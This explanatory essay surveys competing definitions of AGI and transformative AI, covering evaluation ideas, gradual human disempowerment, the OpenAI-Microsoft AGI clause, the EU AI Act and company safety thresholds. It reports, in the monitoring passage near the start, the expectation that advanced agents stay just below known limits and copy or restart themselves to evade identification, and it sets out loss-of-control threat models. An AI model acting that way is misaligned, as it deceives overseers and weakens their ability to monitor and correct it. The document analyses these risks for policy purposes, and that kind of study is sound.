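Most of these definitions don't come close to specifying a test, but an evaluator using them would examine different things. For example, an insurer might staff a claims office with thirty AI agents and five people.

| Account | What the evaluator would do in the claims office |
|---|---|
| Hutchins | Follow a claim from first letter to payment, recording where each fact is stored and who or what checks it |
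| Bostrom | Compare the office with the best existing organisations across many kinds of work |
| Drexler | Request a service for a new type of claim, then record how long it takes to build and how much of the work people do |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Look for tasks that the agents can solve together but not alone, and track how quickly their range grows |
| Evans and colleagues | Keep the same agents and people, change their roles, and see whether the results change |
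| Weyl | Watch whether the office notices its own mistakes and adapts when a flood brings in unfamiliar claims |
| Bakshi | Change a rule in July and see whether the agents leave June's claims alone and can argue a disputed case from earlier decisions |

The same office could do very well on some of these measurements and badly on others. For example, it might adapt quickly to the flood, but only because one experienced employee spots every mistake. Only a few of the measurements would show this dependence, and the most direct way to check for it would be to see how the office does while that employee is away.

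All these evaluations are harder to carry out than a test of a single model. A laboratory can examine its own model before release, but it can't examine a network that forms afterwards from several companies' agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose continuously monitoring which agents exchange work. They warn that even identifying the agents will be difficult, since an agent may disappear and restart, or create copies and helpers.

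They also expect advanced agents to stay just below any limit they know about, so they want monitors to vary the limits and keep them secret, much as financial auditors don't announce everything they will check. Secret, changing limits may work for detecting a patchwork AGI, but they are less suitable for a legal trigger, because a company can't reasonably be expected to obey a limit it hasn't been told.

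## Definitions by effects on society and by the power AI is given

Testing a model or monitoring a network of agents shows what the AI can do, but a finance minister probably cares more about how it will affect jobs and tax revenue. Effects-based definitions start from that concern and treat test scores as at most a clue to how much AI will change the world.

### Transformative AI

The best-known term of this kind is *transformative AI*, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, first used to help decide where to give money. As the organisation prepared to make AI one of its priorities, Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two events because he believed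 both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%.

The comparison sets a very high bar. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* explains that the organisation means something extremely large, which may differ from what other people mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". Smartphones changed daily life almost everywhere but presumably wouldn't qualify.

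Because the comparison leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology, without their help, and people later credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition;
- it could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages;
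- it is the main driver of such a transition itself, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

AI could meet Karnofsky's definition while lacking many human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it scored zero for hearing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems because their risks and benefits could be enormous, even if they differed from those of a superintelligence.

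Only the condition about surveillance and weapons is purely about effects. The condition about jobs is a capability threshold, since it depends on what AI could do and at what price, even if no employer uses it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, removed this ambiguity by defining transformative AI as AI that transforms society by *replacing* people in at least half of economically useful work. If AI could do most jobs but laws kept people in them, it would meet Karnofsky's definition but not the survey's. An AI weapon that transformed the world without taking anyone's job would also fail to meet the survey's definition.

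Both versions leave out smaller changes that a government might want to prepare for. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed three grades. *Narrowly transformative* AI could lead to practically irreversible change in one area of society, such as warfare or education. *Transformative* AI could do so across most important aspects of life. *Radically transformative* AI could also drastically change measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that had seemed permanent.

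### Knowing in time

An effects-based definition describes what most people fear or hope for from AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that terms for a form of AI, such as AGI, can miss these effects. A system that isn't fully general may still do great harm, and "real AGI" may always seem imminent. An official watching for transformative AI would have no reason to ignore a narrow system that was changing how wars are fought.

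The drawback is that the official may recognise the transition only after it has happened. The same review mentions a proposed requirement that a regulatory definition should let people judge a model in advance, ideally before deployment, which a definition based on actual effects can't do. Even the Industrial Revolution would have been hard to recognise from a single year's figures, because growth averaged below 3% a year and was extraordinary because it continued for decades.

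Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify AI by its *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain beforehand what a system will lead to. Their definition can therefore be applied before the change happens, but applying it requires a forecast. Maya and Tom, who gave the newspaper the same odds of office job losses for opposite reasons, could agree about every test result of a new model and still disagree about how to classify it, because Tom expects employers to respond to it quickly and Maya doesn't.

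### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" although both transformed society. They contrast this view with the tendency to treat AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They describe current AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future and recommend that people treat it that way.

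The prediction depends on distinguishing three stages that people often treat as one. *Invention* produces new methods and capabilities, *innovation* turns them into useful products, and *diffusion* spreads those products through society. In Jotwell's review of their work, the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank distinguish early adoption, when individuals use AI to make simple apps, from later adaptation, when people might expect software tailored to them.

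Each stage can delay the next. Before a law firm benefits from a better model, somebody has to build a product that lawyers can trust, the firm has to train its staff and reorganise their work, and courts may need rules about its use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. Herrera (2026) similarly argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that investment builds the infrastructure that makes capability possible, but capability creates only the possibility of higher productivity.

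This view is compatible with Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. He specified how large the transition must be but not how fast, and the Industrial Revolution was slow. The two views conflict only if one also assumes that the change will come soon after the capability.

### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, written soon after OpenAI released its model o3, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to AGI directly. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which exploded unmistakably in front of the Manhattan Project's scientists and changed world politics almost at once. They think no particular level of AI capability would stand out as AGI, and that little would happen on the day an AI reached it.

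They find a fatal flaw in each of three kinds of definition. Definitions based on an AI's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands causes, are hard to test because researchers can't easily observe those workings. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build AI that scores well on them without being useful. Definitions based on impact suit their interests best, but such definitions describe the state of the world and can't be checked in a laboratory.

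Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the last problem with a medical researcher. Part of the job is to run experiments on people, which they say society should not and will not let an AI do on its own authority. So the AI can't outperform the researcher at the whole job, however capable it is. Morris and colleagues would reply that a test need only show that AI *could* do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can show even this, because it can't reproduce the complications of a real workplace realistically enough. They conclude that people could call an AI system AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

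They also object to the test in OpenAI's charter, that AI outperform people at "most economically valuable work", because that work will keep changing. Once machines do a task cheaply, it loses value and people move to other tasks. Karnofsky's list of jobs from 2016 avoids this problem, but it measures AI against an economy that is gradually disappearing.

The essay's title is somewhat stronger than its argument supports. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and that it might have some sudden effects even if diffusion stayed slow. They want early-warning systems for it. That would make automated AI research a milestone worth watching, as Helen Toner also suggests. Their objection is then to using AGI as the milestone, since AI might meet a definition of AGI without being close to improving itself,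 or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

### Later clarifications and objections

In their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify their view and stand by it. They noticed a surge of interest after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, but warn that anyone persuaded by that disappointment may have misunderstood the thesis. A weak model is little evidence of how long good ones take to spread. By the same reasoning, an impressive model such as GPT-6 Astra would not refute their view, but rapid changes in how most firms work would. They also admit that their worldview can seem almost tautological, but observe that the opposing superintelligence worldview seems equally obvious to the people who hold it.

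Narayanan gave a more specific account in a debate with Ajeya Cotra, published as Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers won't always have to write special code for each one. But AI can often learn this only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it learns. Cotra asked what would happen if AI got better at applying what it learned in areas with plentiful data to areas with little. An AI that had practised on millions of simulated bookings might then need very little experience at an actual travel agency. This is probably the most useful question in the dispute, because the two sides expect different answers and evidence could settle it.

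Other critics accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion but reject the name "normal technology". The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that organisations change slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their usage is consistent, since they call electricity normal too, but a reader who sees only the title will still expect something much less dramatic than electricity.

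In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers on AGI for imagining that it will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress. Anyone who leaves law firms, courts and ministries out of an account of AI's effects has to assume that these institutions will either adapt at once or stop mattering.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's second distinction, which concerns danger, is between *capability*, an AI's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and *power*, its ability to change its surroundings. They regard capability as a property of the AI system, but think its power depends on where people deploy it and what they let it do.

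Definitions of advanced AI often mix what an AI can do with what it is allowed to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" and describes it partly by abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels. But he also describes an AI that takes actions on the internet, orders materials and gives directions to people. To order materials, an AI needs an account with a supplier and permission to spend money, as well as the ability to place the order.

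Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight, however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have good reasons to deploy AI only with adequate oversight, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary. They also argue that people already perform close to the best possible level in skills such as persuasion and forecasting, which would limit how much more power AI could gain by becoming more capable.

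*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) starts from the same facts and concludes that AI is already more than a tool. It proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises, because AI systems already screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with little human involvement, and so exercise the kind of influence that people associate with institutions. It does not claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. An AI would belong in this category because of its position in society, so a system that controlled access to housing might qualify before a more capable one that only solved equations.

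### One model in two benefits offices

Imagine two government offices that decide disability benefit claims using the same model and software. The model reaches the correct decision in 95% of test cases. In the advisory office, it recommends a decision to a clerk. In the automated office, it decides the case and nobody can appeal.

| | Advisory office | Automated office |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 95% | 95% |
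| Permissions | Reads the file and drafts a recommendation | Grants or refuses the claim and controls the payment |
| Review | A clerk checks each case, and claimants can appeal to a tribunal | None |
| Liability | The agency answers for its clerk's decision | The agency and the software supplier may each blame the other |
| Ability to stop it | Clerks can carry on without it | No trained staff remain, so stopping it also stops new payments |

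Suppose each office handles 10,000 claims a year, and the model does as well on real claims as on the test. It gets 500 wrong in each office. In the advisory office, clerks correct 300 of these and the tribunal another 80, which leaves 120 wrong decisions. In the automated office, all 500 stand. The model is equally capable in both, but more than four times as many people get a wrong decision in the automated office.

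The law may be badly prepared for automated government offices. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that due process rules presuppose a human decision-maker, and that standards for giving reasons and for judicial review are still tied to human officials. A claimant refused by an automated office has no official to ask for the explanation they would normally seek.

The model's power also depends on how carefully clerks review its recommendations, not just on the written rules. If the advisory office gives its clerks 30 seconds per case, they may approve almost every recommendation, and the model would then decide nearly as much as it does in the automated office. An inspector would need to find out how often clerks overrule the model and whether they are right to do so.

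Someone who defines AGI by a capability threshold can accept all of this and still leave it out of the definition. On this view, every row of the table except the first belongs in a risk assessment. If those rows were part of the definition, the automated office could make the model more intelligent by abolishing appeals, which is absurd. Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction also supports this reply, because it treats capability as a property of the AI and power as something that depends on its surroundings.

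The reply seems right about the word "intelligence". It also relies heavily on the risk assessment, which someone has to require. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says an AI's effects depend on what it can do, what it is permitted to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, and the assessment would have to cover roughly the same things. Neither office needs anything close to AGI to decide benefit claims, so a duty to assess risk that began only at AGI would never apply to the office where 500 people had no remedy.

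### Losing influence without a takeover

The advisory office can keep its clerks, but this may become difficult once the automated office processes claims at a tenth of the cost and the treasury questions the difference. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this sort of pressure, repeated across society, could leave humanity permanently without influence, even if no AI seizes power and each does exactly what its owner asks.

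Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The authors think it matters more that these institutions can't function without human work and thought, a dependence that is easy to overlook because no society has ever been free of it.

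#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Most people can buy coffee because they earn wages, and businesses grow and sell coffee because people can buy it. If AI replaces most workers, most people will no longer have wages to spend, and producers will have less reason to make what people want.

Firms have several incentives to give AI more work and check it less. A firm that checks every AI decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Firms can copy an AI if they have the computing power, but training another human expert takes years. Employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

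The result could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending accounts for 70. Decades later it produces 1,000, and people spend 105. They can buy 50% more, so they may feel richer, but their share of demand has fallen from 70% to 10.5%. Most of the economy now serves other purposes, such as building computing infrastructure for AI. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

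#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread, persist or die out. Harmful ones can spread very well, but until now they have all needed people to carry them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the damage it could do.

AI could remove that limit by creating, choosing and passing on culture itself. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

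People might still make more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which have used modern technology to become more vibrant but remain marginal in the states around them.

#### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helped push states towards public education and wider political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. They can often buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of their citizens or listening to them.

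A state funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. AI might also take over policing and defence. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats its people badly enough risks its own forces turning on it. An automated force might remove both restraints, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need to use another AI to find out what their rights were.

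#### Why one institution may not rescue another

Taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds would solve the economic problem but make the political one more dangerous, because people would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Institutions can also influence each other for bad purposes as easily as for good ones. The tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

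### How far this avoids a threshold

Gradual disempowerment challenges the idea that society should watch for the moment when one AI passes a test, although it is not itself a definition of AGI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no defining event. Thousands of narrow AI systems could together cause this loss of control.

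The argument still depends on capability. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because machines will outcompete them in almost every role. That level of capability is close to the "high-level machine intelligence" in the AI Impacts surveys, which can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The scenario doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a single dominant AI, but in its extreme form, AI as a whole must become about as capable as many definitions of AGI require.

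Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring the loss of human influence directly by tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become. These measures could reveal trouble before it was irreversible, which a comparison with the Industrial Revolution could not. But they would be hard to interpret, because Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers don't yet know how to tell helpful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, or where the tipping points are.

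### Would people let it happen?

Technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this record is a poor guide if AI can do nearly all the work the economy needs. Earlier machines, they say, made workers more productive or took over particular tasks, which left people with other necessary work. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on AI being able to do "nearly all" of the work. If even a modest range of essential jobs still needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power.

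Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people who no longer earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related work on accumulating AI risks, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI companies need customers, engineers, chip factories and stable governments, so if mass unemployment caused a long depression or a political revolt, the progress that was displacing people might stop too. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the economy thrives throughout relative disempowerment, so AI progress need not be interrupted. That answer is weaker for absolute disempowerment,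 in which many people would have little left to lose by resisting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human oversight is a more direct challenge, because they expect a business that deploys unsupervised AI to suffer for it, while Kulveit and colleagues expect its more careful competitors to suffer. Both predictions can be true at different times. Supervision pays for itself while AI makes costly mistakes, but once AI makes fewer mistakes than its supervisors, dropping supervision saves more. The advisory office's clerks are worth their wages while they correct 300 errors a year. If a better model made only 20, the treasury would find their wages much harder to justify, even though the clerks would still be the only people there who could refuse to carry out a bad policy.

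Sienicki and Sienicki argue, however, that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, as long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the AI and have institutions able to change the arrangement. For the automated office, this would mean checking whether a newly elected government could bring back human decisions and appeals. The government would need legal authority, money for wages and people who still knew how to assess a claim.

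## Definitions set by contracts, laws and safety policies

A law that restored human decisions and appeals in the automated benefits office would have to specify which systems it covers, and the agency and its supplier would have reason to dispute the wording. The definition of AGI has had similar stakes once, in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. For almost seven years, Microsoft would have lost rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI had arrived.

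### The OpenAI-Microsoft AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. According to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power. The companies' contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This matches the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, so the contract had the same gaps.

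In November 2023, VentureBeat reported, citing OpenAI's own account of its structure, that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. The resulting system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. He was more worried about the conflict of interest. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission, while Microsoft had invested to make a profit, and a declaration of AGI would bring these aims into conflict.

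The six directors included Altman, Greg Brockman and Helen Toner, who now considers the term "AGI" almost useless. Within days of VentureBeat's report, the board dismissed Altman. He returned less than a week later under an agreement that left only one of the six on the new board. The group with the power to declare AGI had therefore changed almost completely without any change in AI capabilities.

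The definition also changed, at least in private. In December 2024 The Information reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that under a 2023 agreement AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but this criterion concerns what the systems are able to earn, so someone would still have to make a forecast. It is also a poor guide to ability, since a mediocre chatbot with a billion subscribers might meet it while a brilliant scientific AI that its owner gave away might not. The criterion makes more sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until it could pay its early backers in full.

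In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure itself as a more conventional company, and the two renegotiated. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. The new terms also changed what depended on one:

- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
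- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

The panel made it harder for OpenAI to end the payments by declaring AGI on its own. OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel's published role was to verify a declaration, not to look for AGI itself. The announcement left out who would sit on the panel and what evidence would satisfy it. Another term limited any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before a declaration. The companies set this limit as an amount of computing power because they needed one that engineers could apply during ordinary work.

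In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, published by Microsoft, that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the panel and the conditions attached to AGI had both been removed. Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract supports both accounts. The negotiators had replaced AGI with two dates and a sum of money, all of which can be verified.

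The clause ended about four months before Brockman said that, for him personally, AGI was here. Under the October terms, a formal statement by OpenAI that AGI had been reached could have been the first step towards ending its payments to Microsoft, so the exact meaning of his remark would have mattered to Microsoft.

The Decoder points out that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed a deal that depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since turned to another goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and say they will "define what that means" at that point. If money ever depends on that goal, they will again have the problem of defining it.

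Other milestones are secret. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and GeekWire found in the filings that it could have to pay $35 billion of this if OpenAI goes public or meets a milestone whose definition is blacked out. Some journalists guessed that the milestone was AGI, but Altman said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Unlike lawmakers, who have to publish their definitions, two companies can agree to any definition they like and keep it secret.

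### How the EU's AI Act avoids the term

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't use AGI as a legal category. Companies that provide models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

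A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the definition compares models with other models, officials don't have to decide whether a system matches a median adult or a leading expert. The standard also rises as the best models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 might fall short in 2026 even though it is just as dangerous.

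The Act partly solves this by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Engineers estimate the total for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from, and then by six, because each parameter needs about six operations per token. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

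A company whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. To do so it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

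- the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on tests of capability, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use it;
- the number of registered end-users.

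The last two criteria are irrelevant to measuring intelligence, but they matter here because the law's purpose is to limit harm. If two companies offered identical models, the Commission might have a stronger case for designating the one with 20,000 business customers than the one with 200, because a fault in it would reach a hundred times as many businesses. The EU has in effect combined what Narayanan and Kapoor call capability with some of what they call power in one legal test, so the Commission's decision to designate a model does not establish how intelligent it is.

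### American laws, and a bill that names superintelligence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also relies on computing power, but its threshold is ten times as high. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which, together with the companies they own or belong to, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses computing power and revenue.

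A developer's revenue is an even weaker indicator of what its model can do than computing power. California uses revenue to decide which developers can afford to meet heavier requirements. A university that trained a very large model would have to disclose some information about it, while a company the size of Google would also have to publish a full safety framework and follow it. This is a reasonable way to divide the burden, as long as nobody takes a small developer's lighter duties as a sign that its model is safe.

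In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

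An AI that only matches people on most tasks, which most researchers would call AGI, could meet the performance part of this test. The control part is a judgement about danger, so a system that far surpassed every scientist but could not modify itself would not be superintelligent under the bill. The duty to submit a system for testing depends on whether its training took more than 10^26 operations, not on whether it meets the senators' definition. Superintelligence is one of the things the testers would look for.

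### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the operative text, which concerns "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". A company can therefore accept the accord's duties without believing that it has built superintelligence or that anyone ever will.

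Those duties come in four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor, and to make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is voluntary and does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but legislators would first have to define "frontier model".

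An executive order of the same day told the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The White House justified the change by saying that current technology far exceeds what people imagined when the older term came into use. On this usage, superintelligence is just another name for AI, so Musk's November announcement that it had arrived could have been made truthfully decades ago. The order is limited to what the law allows because existing statutes define "artificial intelligence" and a president can't amend them by order.

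The new name also appears in diplomacy. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In the American account, reported by Axios, both sides agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the phrase, but in its own statement, as The Express Tribune reported, it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can meet under different names because nothing yet depends on the name. If they ever agreed to limit superintelligence, they would need a legal definition so that inspectors knew which systems the limit covered.

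In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A title like that can direct attention and money even if no one defines superintelligence. The force would need a definition only if it had to decide which companies it had authority over.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies' own safety policies mostly don't rely on AGI either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

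Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither criterion requires the model to write good essays, recognise faces or remember earlier conversations, so a system could be Critical while scoring zero for long-term memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test.

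OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

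The designation and Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" came in the same week and concerned the same model, but only the designation changed what OpenAI had to do. The wording of 7 August amounted to "we can't rule it out", which can be a good enough reason to act under a safety rule, because a few weeks of unnecessary caution do much less harm than a serious attack. It would be a very bad reason to end someone's contractual right to billions of dollars.

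Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that policy should follow specific dangerous capabilities instead of AGI. AI's abilities are uneven, so an AI might be able to help make a pathogen, attack a power grid or automate AI research long before it matched people at everything else. A government that waited for AGI would act too late on the earliest of these dangers. It would also learn little from the announcement of AGI about which defences to build, whereas officials who know that a model can attack a power grid also know whom to contact.

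This seems right for most safety rules. It doesn't conflict with Hendrycks's later work on defining AGI, because that test is meant to compare a machine's abilities with a person's, not to trigger duties. However, somebody has to think of each danger on a list in advance. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks in 2025, for example, so a model that became extraordinarily persuasive would not cross any threshold there. A measure of general ability can serve as a warning to look for dangers missing from the list, even if it is too vague to trigger duties by itself.

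Companies that set their own thresholds also judge whether their models meet them. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, tested Astra against it and announced the result. California's law lets large developers choose their thresholds, but they must publish them and can face penalties for not following their own frameworks.

### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in business administration at a Mexican university, proposes a way to examine any definition of AGI before a government relies on it. He asks whether independent judges could use the definition to settle a public claim that AGI has arrived, even when powerful companies want a particular answer. He does not try to establish the term's true meaning.

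He rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- *Operationalizability*: whether competent people who apply it could agree on the result, including when a system has failed.
- *Generality*: whether it requires success across very different areas that nobody can swap for easier ones after seeing the scores.
- *Autonomy*: whether it makes clear if a system must act on its own initiative. Either answer is acceptable, but leaving the question open is not.
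- *Reference standard*: whether it specifies what the AI must match, such as a median adult or an expert.
- *Stability*: whether the same rule gives comparable results over time, with any changes recorded and applied only to later cases.

He refuses to add the ratings up, because a good score on one criterion shouldn't hide a bad score on another. He rates OpenAI's charter definition "partial" on all five criteria. These ratings fairly summarize the AGI clause's difficulties, since both companies could use the wording to support their positions, but neither could use it to win the argument.

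In a separate audit, Aguilera Briones records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, what outside check exists, and who can revise the rule. He doesn't treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong. He compares such a definition to a safety standard drafted by the company it regulates, which might be technically excellent but would still need an independent check. Three of the definitions above differ clearly in his audit.

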